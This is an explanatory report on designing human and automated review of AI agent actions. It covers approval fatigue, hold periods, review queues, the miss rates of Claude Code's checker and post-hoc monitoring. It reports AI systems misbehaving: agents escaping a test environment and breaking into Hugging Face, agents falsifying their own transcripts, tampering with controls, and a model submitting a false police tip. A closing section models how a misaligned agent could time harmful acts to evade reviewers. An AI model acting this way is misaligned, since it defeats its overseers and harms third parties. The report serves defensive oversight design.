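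Some details of the payment rules would work well for agents. The firm can release a refund as soon as the manager approves it, as UK banks must once they are satisfied, and its alert can explain why the system held the refund. The firm also needs to protect the hold from changes. In its April paper, the RBI proposed a 24-hour wait before a customer could replace a trusted person or a vulnerable customer could opt out. An agent that can add accounts to the list of exempt recipients can avoid the hold, so only a person should be able to change that list.

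India's November draft also includes a "stop switch", which lets customers block all future payments they would initiate from their account. MK reports that turning it off would require authentication at least as strong as turning it on. The switch does not stop existing recurring payments, so if the firm builds one for its agent, it should also decide what happens to the emails and payments the agent has already scheduled.

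## How long a review takes and how much it catches

A reviewer who has an hour to check an action may not use it, and even with enough time she may judge wrongly. A gate sets no time limit, but people did badly in the largest test of how they behave at one, which comes from coding agents.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

By default, Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask users to approve commands before it ran them. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most subscription plans. In this mode, an automated checker reviews actions and blocks the risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the checker with people.

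Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

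The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%, while the checker stopped 937, or 89%. The checker blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked only six that the checker had allowed.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

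Requiring approval from both the tester and the checker would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the checker alone. The testers caught 5% of the commands that the checker missed and 15% of those it blocked, which suggests that the checker's misses were hard for people to catch too.

The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed the same. A permission prompt stays on the screen until the user answers, so the testers had no time limit, although they may have wanted to finish the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this kind of decline approval fatigue. People who approve one routine prompt after another stop paying close attention and don't easily switch from quick, habitual judgement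 to slow, deliberate judgement mid-task.

The 13.6% figure comes from one situation. The code didn't belong to the testers, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them, and a developer protecting a real database might check more carefully. But feeling that they were in a test may have made the testers more careful than they would otherwise have been. All the sessions involved coding, and recognising a dangerous command takes technical knowledge. An office manager may find it easier to spot a refund of £800 where £80 was due.

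Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed in a blog post that the checker is better than constant prompts, but he wanted more independent confirmation. He also pointed out that the checker let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. In the sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so some of the difference could come from who uses each mode and what they use it for.

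### Rejecting a command and rejecting a plan

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of permission prompts. These rates don't measure how carefully people review or what share of harmful actions they catch. Suppose 2% of commands are harmful. A perfect reviewer would reject 2% of commands. A reviewer who rejected 3% at random would have a similar rejection rate but would let through 97% of the harmful commands.

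Plans also give users more to disagree with. A user might reject a safe plan because it does more than they asked for, or because they thought of a better approach. The 39% does show that people don't approve everything an agent proposes. It also fits the idea that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. To test this, researchers would have to plant dangerous steps in plans and count how many users notice.

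Even a careful review of a plan doesn't cover its effects. Experienced developers tend to trust an agent's plan to show accurately what it will do, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite. But a plan to remove duplicate customers wouldn't reveal that three of them are relatives who share an email address. A manager would do better to review the plan and the exact list of records than to approve every command the agent runs.

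An operator can look for signs that a reviewer has stopped reading. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way for financial firms to state what an agent may do and how much it does without a person. Under this scheme, a firm's claim about an agent's level of autonomy fails if the approval logs show "reflexive acceptance". One sign would be an approval that comes too quickly. At 240 words a minute, a 480-word email takes two minutes to read, so a manager who approves it in three seconds hasn't read it. A slow approval proves less, since she may have left the email open without reading it. The firm could instead test reviewers by occasionally planting a wrong refund that the system can't actually pay, as Anthropic's study did with commands.

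### Whether a forced pause improves judgement

If reviewers click too quickly, the system could make them wait. Hospitals have tried this to stop doctors from entering orders in the wrong patient's record. In *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015) studied five emergency departments that added a dialog at the start of each ordering session. The dialog asked the doctor to confirm the patient's identity but didn't accept an answer for the first 2.5 seconds. The researchers estimated the number of mistakes by counting orders that someone cancelled and then re-entered for a different patient.

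Wrong-patient orders fell by 30% after the dialog was introduced, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The drop held up when the researchers used hospital inpatients as a comparison group. After two years the rate was still 24.8% lower than before the change, so most of the benefit lasted after the dialog had become routine. Doctors were not randomly assigned to the dialog, however, and other changes in the departments could have contributed.

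Doctors viewed the dialog for an average of 4.2 seconds, or 4.9 seconds when they reported having the wrong patient. Preventing one error took 1.5 hours of doctors' time, or about 1,300 dialogs. The dialogs added an average of 2.1 minutes to each doctor's shift.

The dialog both delayed doctors and asked them a question, and Green and colleagues compared it with having no dialog, so the pause may not have been what helped. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes a randomised trial by Adelman and colleagues that required doctors to act instead of making them wait for a timer. One group had to click to confirm the patient's name, gender and age, and another had to type the patient's initials, gender and age. Both methods reduced wrong-patient orders, and typing the details cut them by 41%. Asking doctors about the most likely mistake may therefore help more than making them wait a few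 seconds.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested a longer pause with AI advice. In an online experiment, 199 people looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. Some received suggestions from a simulated AI that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. These appeared either immediately or only after the participant had waited 30 seconds, clicked a button or given their own answer. The table covers the questions the AI got wrong.

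| Condition | Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Suggestion after a wait, a click or a first answer | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | Not applicable | 49% |

The effects of the wait, the click and the first answer did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that waiting 30 seconds is better than one click. People who faced one of these obstacles still did worse than people with no AI. Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, people who faced an obstacle found the right ingredient 57% of the time, compared with 56% for people who saw the suggestion at once. A firm might still want the obstacle if one bad email does far more harm than several needless rejections.

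In this experiment the wait came before the suggestion, so people could study the photo and form their own view. A hold period usually starts when the agent's proposal appears, so the reviewer already has an answer to agree with. The firm could copy the experiment more closely by showing the manager a customer's payments and asking what refund is due before revealing the agent's figure.

This approach doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. The study had 373 participants, more than the meal experiment. *AI Watchdog* and Buçinca and colleagues report that people who enjoy effortful thinking tended to benefit more in both studies, so a pause may be least helpful to the reviewers who most need it.

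A delay could even make a bad proposal more convincing, because a reviewer who mistakes a slow agent for a careful one may check its work less. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of an AI's answer. Those who waited two seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful than the others did, but the length of the wait didn't change how people used the system.

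*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reviews earlier work in which people adjusted their pace to the system's. Very short waits rushed them into errors, while moderate waits helped them stay in control. In one study, users skimmed when there was too little friction and were burdened when there was too much. The best pause for reviewing a one-line refund is therefore unlikely to suit a long email.

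### How long a request waits for its reviewer

Even a careful reviewer can read only one request at a time. Suppose the manager needs two minutes per request on average, so she can handle 30 an hour. Requests arrive at random, and some take longer than others. The simplest standard model of a queue then gives:

average hours to an answer = 1 ÷ (requests she can handle per hour − requests arriving per hour)

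At 15 requests an hour, the average is 1/15 of an hour, or four minutes, with two minutes of waiting and two of review. In the model, the share of requests that she fails to answer within t hours is e^(−spare capacity × t), where spare capacity is the difference in the brackets above. At 27 requests an hour, her spare capacity is three requests an hour, so the share she fails to answer within 15 minutes is e^(−3 × 0.25), or 47%.

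| Requests per hour | Average time to an answer | Share that misses a 15-minute window | Window needed to answer 95% in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 minutes | 2% | 12 minutes |
| 24 | 10 minutes | 22% | 30 minutes |
| 27 | 20 minutes | 47% | 1 hour |
| 29 | 1 hour | 78% | 3 hours |

An increase from 27 requests an hour to 29 triples the average time, because her spare capacity falls from three requests an hour to one. At 30 or more an hour, the queue keeps growing. Requests pile up even when she has time to spare overall, because she can't use a quiet ten minutes to review requests that haven't arrived yet.

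In the model, the reviewer works through the requests in order, never takes a break, and reviews each one even if its window has closed. If she skipped the expired requests, she would reach the others sooner, but with release on silence the expired ones would already have gone out unread. Agents also tend to send requests in bursts, such as 40 refunds at once, which makes the waits longer. An attacker could cause a burst deliberately.

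The effect of a longer window depends on how well she reviews the requests she reaches:

share of harmful actions stopped = share answered in time × catch rate

Suppose the manager gets 27 requests an hour and harmful ones take no longer to review than others. She answers 53% in time with a 15-minute window and 78% with a 30-minute window. If her catch rate is 80%, the longer window raises the share of harmful actions she stops from 42% to 62%. If it is 13.6%, like that of Anthropic's testers, the share rises from 7% to 11%. Extra time helps an attentive reviewer much more, and attention tends to fall as the number of requests grows. At this pace she would pass her fiftieth request in less than two hours.

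The firm can shorten the queue without lengthening the window. At 27 requests an hour, adding a second reviewer cuts the average time to an answer from 20 minutes to 2.5, and each person sees half as many requests. With one reviewer and an automated checker that handled half the requests, the average would be 3.6 minutes. If the one reviewer worked without a checker but read twice as fast, it would be 1.8 minutes, but she would probably miss more. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention, which the firm could do if it trained a second person.

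### Automated checks before the action

An automated checker avoids most of this queue because it can review many actions at once, usually within seconds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version of the checker from the tester experiment. The agent can read files and edit those inside the user's project without a check. For riskier actions, such as most system commands, a language model first answers yes or no to whether the action should be blocked, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it answers yes, it reviews the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

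Anthropic measured the results with and without the slower step.

| Procedure | Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real tool calls | Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real cases | Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 artificial cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The extra reasoning reduced the number of harmless calls blocked from about 850 to about 40, but it let more dangerous ones through. This is partly because the checker reconsiders only the calls it first blocked, so the second look can release a dangerous call but can't catch one that the first look missed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed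 to let it overwrite the project's history.

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since improved the checker, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in tests with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company.

Hidden effects are a problem for this checker too. Willison imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a program that fetches some files before a test, but also steals the user's data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this.

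When the checker blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks a person, or ends the session if it has no way to ask one. The person sees far fewer requests than before, which should reduce fatigue, but these requests may also be the hardest to judge.

Anthropic still recommends that people carefully review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves instead of relying on the checker. The tester experiment doesn't contradict this advice, because it measured how much attention people typically give a prompt, which is much less than they could give. But an operator who relies on human review needs a way to check that reviewers are being careful.

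### Checks after the action

A review after the fact doesn't make the user wait, but it comes too late to prevent the effect and can only lead to a repair or stop the agent from going further. Tarre reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (March 2026) that OpenAI used a model to review its internal agents' sessions after they ended and send suspicious ones to people. The delay before a review therefore depends on the length of the session. If an agent deletes a database at 10:00 and keeps working until 18:00, the review starts eight hours after the deletion.

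By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a layered system in which probes read signals inside the model, a second model reviews its behaviour, and an investigating agent and an automated investigation follow before people respond. OpenAI says it aims to let people intervene "before incidents escalate".

How late such a review can come and still prevent harm depends on how quickly the incident develops. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its incident report, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team "more than a day" before the break-in. A review several hours after the first suspicious step could therefore still have prevented it. The estimate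 is OpenAI's own and concerns a system that wasn't running at the time. A single wrong refund may also have nothing suspicious before it to trigger an alert.

A later review also needs an accurate record. Henry cites an investigation in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. The record, like the review timer, should therefore be kept where the agent can't change it.

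Checks before and after an action can be combined. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic now uses a classifier to detect attempts to escape the test environment during its own tests. The classifier blocks the attempt before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also used automated monitors to search transcripts of recent tests for escapes.

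### A false tip to the police

Some mistakes go unnoticed for longer than any hold an operator could tolerate. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them in October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date as 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted the form. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

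A hold lasting until Anthropic discovered the mistake would have made the agent useless for ordinary web forms, even if that discovery came some weeks before Anthropic told the police. A hold of a few minutes could have been enough if a person or an automated checker had examined the form in that time. Someone who knew that the task was a made-up exercise wouldn't have needed to investigate the murder to see that the tip shouldn't go to the police.

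## What waiting costs users and operators

A hold that stopped the false tip to the Philadelphia police would also have delayed every harmless form the agent submitted. Waiting creates four separate problems for users and operators, and reducing one can make another worse.

| Cost | Example at the firm | What makes it larger |
|---|---|---|
| Idle agent time | The agent can't finish the emails until the manager approves the refunds | Many holds in a row |
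| Interruption | The manager stops her own work to read an alert | Many separate alerts |
| Lost value | A thief keeps using a stolen password while the request to block it waits | Urgency |
| Abandoned safeguards | The owner gets tired of prompts and lets the agent skip review | Frequent prompts that seem pointless |

### How long an agent sits idle

A hold of fixed length lengthens a short job proportionally more than a long one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code. A turn runs from the moment the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a five-minute hold would make it almost eight times as long. By January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, up from 25 minutes the previous autumn. The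 same hold would lengthen a 45-minute turn by 11%.

The number of held actions matters even more. Suppose an agent makes 500 tool calls a day, one after another, and each held call waits five minutes. Holding all of them would add nearly 42 hours to each day's work. Holding only 0.8% of them, the share judged irreversible in Anthropic's study, would add 20 minutes.

That percentage comes from a sample of 998,481 calls made through Anthropic's public API, which Claude classified rather than a person. Almost half were for software engineering, and tasks with many small steps, such as repeated file edits, counted more than tasks with few. An agent that mostly handles refunds and emails would probably have a much higher percentage.

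Waiting does little harm if nobody needs the result yet, but even a short question can waste hours if nobody is there to answer it. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and left him three proposed code changes. If it had stopped for approval at 10:05 p.m., after he had gone to bed, it would have sat idle all night, even if he needed only two seconds to answer.

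Waiting can also break the software that runs the agent. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guidance page from Amazon Web Services, describes a service where a program that handles the wait badly stops answering health checks, and the service ends the session after 15 minutes. The reviewer might then approve an action that no agent is left to carry out.

### What delay people say they accept

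There seems to be no published survey of how long end users would let an agent wait for approval. The closest evidence is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed agent developers about the longest response time acceptable for their systems. Of the 53 who answered for an agent already in use, 66% allowed minutes or longer, and 17% had set no limit.

The researchers also interviewed 20 teams. Fifteen had agents that could work in the background, and some of these processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. The other five had agents that needed to respond in real time, including voice agents.

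Many of these developers could accept slow agents because the agents replaced slow human work. Teams whose agents took minutes said the agents were still ten times faster than people. An agent that prepares a clinic's insurance requests could therefore probably wait ten minutes for a review, while a voice agent could not wait ten seconds. But the survey asked about total response time, not time spent waiting for approval, and the developers were answering on behalf of their users.

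### What people do about prompts

Anthropic's autonomy study found that more experienced users were more likely to let Claude Code act without asking permission. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

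The data fits that explanation but doesn't show that watching is as safe as approving each action. An interruption prevents an effect only if it comes before the commit point, and automatic approval removes the wait that would guarantee the user a chance to step in. Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or corrections. In 17% of cases, users found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, so some of the extra interruptions may be complaints about waiting.

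By the summer of 2026, many users were avoiding the prompts. Anthropic reported in August that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users had at some point either used this bypass or told the agent to stop asking about system commands. About half of the command-line version's active users had also written rules that approve certain commands in advance. Some of these rules are harmless, but many allow any program written in a language such as Python, which leaves almost no check.

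A safeguard protects only the sessions in which people leave it on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict check stops 80% of harmful actions but users turn it off in 25% of sessions. If harmful actions are equally common in all sessions, the check stops 60% of them overall. A milder check that stops 70%, but that users turn off in only 5% of sessions, stops 66.5%. Sessions without checks may also be riskier than average, because people may turn the checks off for their longest jobs, and that would widen the gap between the two.

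Anthropic also reports that business users who adopted auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes. As in Anthropic's comparison of harmful actions, users chose the mode themselves. People who write a lot of code have more reason to adopt it, so the gap could exist even if removing prompts had no effect on output. The count also doesn't measure how large or useful the changes were. Anthropic could estimate the effect by giving auto mode to a random half of its users first and comparing the two halves.

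Even enthusiastic users keep some prompts. The Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all his own code, but he checks each review the agent writes of a colleague's work before it goes out. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto verifies every call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve emails or chat messages. Vorwerck was writing for Anthropic about satisfied customers, so their enthusiasm isn't evidence of what users typically think. But they chose to wait for the kinds of action that the firm would find hardest to undo.

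### When a check saves time

A check can also shorten a job, because an agent that makes an early mistake may build an hour of work on it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, modelled this trade-off. At each check, the user confirms the result so far. If it is wrong, she looks through the steps since the last check to find the first error and corrects it, and the agent redoes everything from that point. For each place where the next check could go, the model adds up:

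expected time = time to confirm + (chance that all is right × expected time for the rest) + the sum, over each possible first error, of its chance × (time to find, correct and redo + expected time from there)

The model then chooses the checks that give the lowest total.

A two-step job shows how this works. Suppose the firm's agent calculates the refunds and then writes emails that quote them. Each step takes two minutes and has a 10% chance of being wrong. The manager needs ten seconds to confirm a result and five seconds to inspect one step when she is looking for an error. She will check at the end in any case. An extra check after the refunds has three effects:

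- If the refunds are right (90% of the time), the check costs ten seconds, or 9 seconds on average.
- If the refunds are wrong (10%), the agent hasn't yet written emails that it would have to redo. This saves 120 seconds, or 12 on average.
- If the refunds are right but the emails are wrong (9%), she doesn't have to inspect the refunds again. This saves five seconds, or about half a second on average.

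The extra check therefore saves about 3.5 seconds each time the agent attempts the job. The table gives the total time for checking and redoing, including time spent on repeated errors. It leaves out the first run and the time to explain each correction, which are the same with or without the extra check.

| Time per step | Chance that a step is wrong | Check after each step | Check only at the end |
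|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 10% | 50 seconds | 54 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 10% | 30 seconds | 24 seconds |
| 2 minutes | 2% | 26 seconds | 18 seconds |

The extra check is worth it only if errors are fairly common and slow to fix. By this formula, fewer checks are worthwhile as agents become more reliable. But the formula counts only time, and an email that reveals a customer's details does harm far beyond the two minutes it takes to rewrite. The firm should keep that check even when it slows the job down.

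Zhou and colleagues tested their model on 48 people who supervised simulated agents in three tasks of 8 to 16 steps: filling a shopping cart, editing images and playing a cooking game. With checks placed by the model, people took an average of 229 seconds to finish, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the intermediate checks.

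Most of the benefit came from early errors, where the checks cut the time by about 29%. They made almost no difference for errors in the middle and added 4.5% to the time for late ones. People also took 38% less time to confirm results at each intermediate check because they had fewer steps to think about.

In real use, the saving would probably be smaller. Every run in the main comparison contained an error, but at the accuracy the researchers assumed, about a third of ordinary runs would contain none, and extra checks would only slow those down. The participants were also already sitting at the screen, whereas the firm's manager took 175 seconds to notice the alert about the emails, nearly five times the average saving of 36 seconds. The experiment compared the extra checks only with a single final check, so it doesn't show whether they are faster than approving every step.

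### When the repair has to wait

Delay does the most damage when something is already going wrong. If a fault overcharges the firm's customers by £50 a minute, a ten-minute review of the repair costs them £500. Suppose one repair in 50 would cause £10,000 of damage, and the reviewer catches 80% of those. The review then prevents £160 of damage on average, less than a third of what it costs.

Users of Compound, a lending service that runs on a blockchain, vote on every change to its software. In 2021, a change took seven days, including a review period, a vote and a final wait, according to Tally Newsletter's *Issue 47*. The delay gives users time to protect their money from a malicious change, or to leave if they disagree with it.

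On 29 September, a faulty update to Compound went live, letting some users claim far more COMP tokens than they were owed. The excess payouts began at about 22:20 UTC, according to Rekt's *Overcompensated*. Within hours, a community member proposed switching off the rewards, but the proposal had to go through the usual process. Bloomberg's *DeFi Platform’s Mistaken Token Giveaway Climbs to $160 Million* reported that nobody had the power to pause the payouts in the meantime.

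On 3 October, before the fault was fixed, a transfer from Compound's reserve moved another 202,000 tokens into the faulty program. Developers had hoped to repair it before then, according to CoinJournal's *Compound bug puts $162 million worth of COMP at risk*. The tokens were worth about $64 million at the price Bloomberg gave, and they brought the total at risk to about 490,000 tokens, or roughly $160 million.

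The first proposal's author cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other services that collect rewards automatically. According to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021), a different repair took effect on 8 October, about nine days after the fault appeared. By then users had returned 163,000 tokens, 130,000 remained unclaimed, and about 200,000 were still missing. Tally Newsletter, using a slightly lower count, valued the loss at around $60 million.

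The delay didn't cause all of this loss. Users had already taken about $70 million by 1 October, according to CoinMarketCap's *Compound’s $150M Bug Fixed but Two-Day Wait Remains*, and even a fast process would have needed time to write a safe repair. But if someone had been able to pause the payouts in the first three days, the transfer on 3 October would have put nothing at risk. The faulty update had also passed a vote, by 729,781 to none. Nobody found the fault in the time the delay allowed for checking, and the same delay then held up the repair.

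An operator can avoid this by letting people stop an agent faster than they can start it. If an agent is sending wrong refunds, anyone in the office should be able to freeze the queue at once, while new refunds still wait for review. Tally Newsletter describes two similar options for Compound. It could give a small group emergency powers, as its competitor Aave does, or allow a faster vote that needs more support.

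Stopping can also do harm. Compound's first proposal, for example, would have harmed the services that relied on Compound. The firm's emergency control should therefore be narrow and easy to reverse. Pausing refunds for an hour would be safer than cutting off the payment provider, which might also block customers' purchases.

### Letting the agent continue during a review

In less urgent cases, an operator can often keep the review and hide much of the wait, for instance by letting the agent continue with work that is easy to discard. OpenAI's coding agent Codex does this by working freely inside a sandbox. A separate reviewing agent steps in only when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary, such as editing files outside the allowed folders.

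At the firm, the agent could draft the emails while the manager reviews the refunds. But this keeps the agent busy only as long as it has other work to do. If her review takes ten minutes and the drafts take four, the agent is still idle for six. And if she changes a refund, the agent has to rewrite the email that quotes it.

*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much time this method can save when the reviewer is software. Checking one answer with another model could take up to 28.9 times as long as producing it. The paper's system starts a check and immediately moves on to the next steps. If the check changes the answer, the system discards the steps that relied on the old one and redoes them.

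| Type of task | Reduction in average time to a fully checked result |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | 21.9% |
| Mathematics | 30.6% |
| Programming | 48.7% |

These figures compare the system with a version that waited for each check. The saving comes at the price of some wasted work:

expected waste = chance that the check changes the answer × cost of the steps done in the meantime

If a check changes one answer in five, and the agent does 30p of further work during each check, the average waste is 6p per check. The researchers used small models that are now old. The tasks produced only text and code, so the system could always discard a bad result, which it couldn't do with a sent email.

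The check on an irreversible action has to finish before the action starts, but it can run alongside other work. *SAVE-WAM* (2026) describes a robot controller that checks the next group of movements while the robot performs the current one. If the check fails, the controller discards the remaining movements and plans again.

The firm could review its 40 emails the same way, in four groups of ten. Suppose the agent needs three minutes to write each group and the manager needs five to read it. If each waits for the other, the job takes 32 minutes. If the agent writes the next group while she reads, the job takes 23 minutes, and she still reads every email before it goes out.

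An agent can also prepare its next action before knowing whether it will need it. *AOSpec* (2026) runs likely next actions early, in isolated copies of the environment. It keeps a result only if the agent then requests exactly that action and the real environment hasn't changed since the copy. The second condition protects against the same problem that a stale approval causes.

### Fewer and larger requests

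Grouping approvals mainly reduces interruptions. Suppose the 40 refunds come up one at a time over an eight-hour day, and the manager needs 30 seconds to judge each one and a minute to get back to her own work. She spends an hour on them. If she reviews them in two batches, she is interrupted only twice and spends 22 minutes. But with a batch every four hours, the average refund waits two hours.

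Groups can also be too large. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, a single check of all the work at the end was slower than several checks of smaller groups when the agent had made an early mistake. The firm might therefore group actions that don't depend on each other, such as refunds to different customers, and separately check any result that later work relies on.

A reviewer can also approve a type of action in advance. AWS advises limiting each approval to a specific command, kind of argument or resource, and making it revocable. The manager might approve all refunds under £20 for duplicate charges until Friday. Approving all refunds without limit would remove her from the process, much as the broad rules that many Claude Code users have written remove them.

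Automated checkers reduce both interruptions and waiting. Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default, according to Vorwerck, though that figure doesn't measure how much sooner it finishes. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* mentions only that the checker may have a small effect on the cost and speed of tool calls. When the checker wrongly blocks a harmless action, the agent typically makes one more attempt instead of waiting for a person.

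## Whether an adversary can exploit a known delay

The costs of waiting are easier to justify if a delay stops deliberate harm as well as accidents. An agent that miscalculates a refund doesn't choose the hour at which it does so, but an adversary can. The adversary might be a misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues goals its operators don't share. It might also be an outsider who steers an agent, for example by planting instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The argument that such an adversary can exploit a known delay has three premises and a conclusion:

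1. The adversary knows how long the delay is and how the review works.
2. It can choose when and how to act.
3. Some of its choices escape review.
4. The delay therefore protects less than its average suggests.

Operators should assume that an adversary knows the delay. Settings files and documentation usually give the length of a hold, and agents read both during ordinary work. Anyone who sees a few harmless requests go through can also work out the delay by timing them. The AI Scientist and the agents in OpenAI's July test tampered with controls, but neither case shows an agent timing a harmful act to evade its reviewers.

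The second premise is only partly true. Planted instructions take effect when an agent happens to read them, so an outsider who plants them may have little control over the timing. A misaligned agent has more control, but only while it is running and has the necessary permissions.

Air pollution monitoring offers evidence of how people respond to predictable checks. Some US air monitors run only once every three, six or twelve days on a published schedule (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2025). *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to study areas with a six-day schedule and found significantly worse air on unmonitored days. The difference came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city risked breaking the legal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the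 cuts. AI agents may behave differently, but the study shows that results from predictable checks can be a poor guide to what happens between them.

Whether the third premise holds depends on what happens when no reviewer responds. If the action goes ahead unless someone objects, an adversary can wait until nobody is on duty. Requiring approval prevents this, but a tired reviewer may still approve the action, as Anthropic's testers increasingly did late in their sessions.

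### The average hour and the worst hour

Suppose a harmful act gains the adversary 1 if reviewers miss it and costs the adversary 4 if they catch it. If q is the chance of being caught, the expected result is:

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 4 = 1 − 5q

This is negative when q is above 20%, so an adversary that weighs gains against losses won't act above that point.

Suppose reviewers work from 9:00 to 17:00 and catch every harmful action they see, and the system releases any action they haven't answered within an hour. They are on duty for 8 hours in 24, so a harmful action at a random hour has about a 33% chance of being caught. That is enough to deter an adversary that doesn't know the reviewers' hours, but one that knows them can act at 20:00 with no chance of being caught.

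| Rule and adversary | Chance of being caught | Expected result for the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Hold runs day and night, adversary acts at a random hour | 33% | −0.67 |
| Hold runs day and night, adversary acts at 20:00 | 0% | +1 |
| Hold runs only in staffed hours, reviewers catch everything | 100% | −4 |
| Hold runs only in staffed hours, reviewers catch 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | +0.32 |

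The average is a reasonable measure of protection against accidents. Against an informed adversary, the operator should look at the lowest chance of being caught among the adversary's options.

Counting the delay only during staffed hours closes the overnight gap, but it also makes legitimate actions wait longer. If requests arrive evenly through the day and night, the average wait rises from one hour to seven, and weekends add more. A fixed 17-hour hold would also guarantee at least one staffed hour on weekdays, but every action would wait the full 17 hours. Alternatively, an automated checker could cover the night. The checker in Anthropic's experiment caught 89% of dangerous commands, well above the 20% threshold, although nobody in that experiment was trying to fool it.

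Finding the act the next morning can also deter an adversary. If the adversary keeps its gain of 1 but still loses 4 when the act is discovered, a chance of discovery above 25% is enough to deter it.

All of this assumes that the adversary loses something by being caught. An outsider who can steer someone else's agent anonymously may lose nothing and try again. If a checker catches 89% of attempts, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 44%. If the operator suspends the agent the first time the checker catches it, that chance falls to 11%, because the adversary gets a second attempt only if the first succeeds.

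### Weaknesses in the rule and their remedies

Leaving nights unstaffed is a flaw in the rule, so the operator can fix it without knowing who might exploit it. Other common weaknesses can also be fixed without identifying the adversary.

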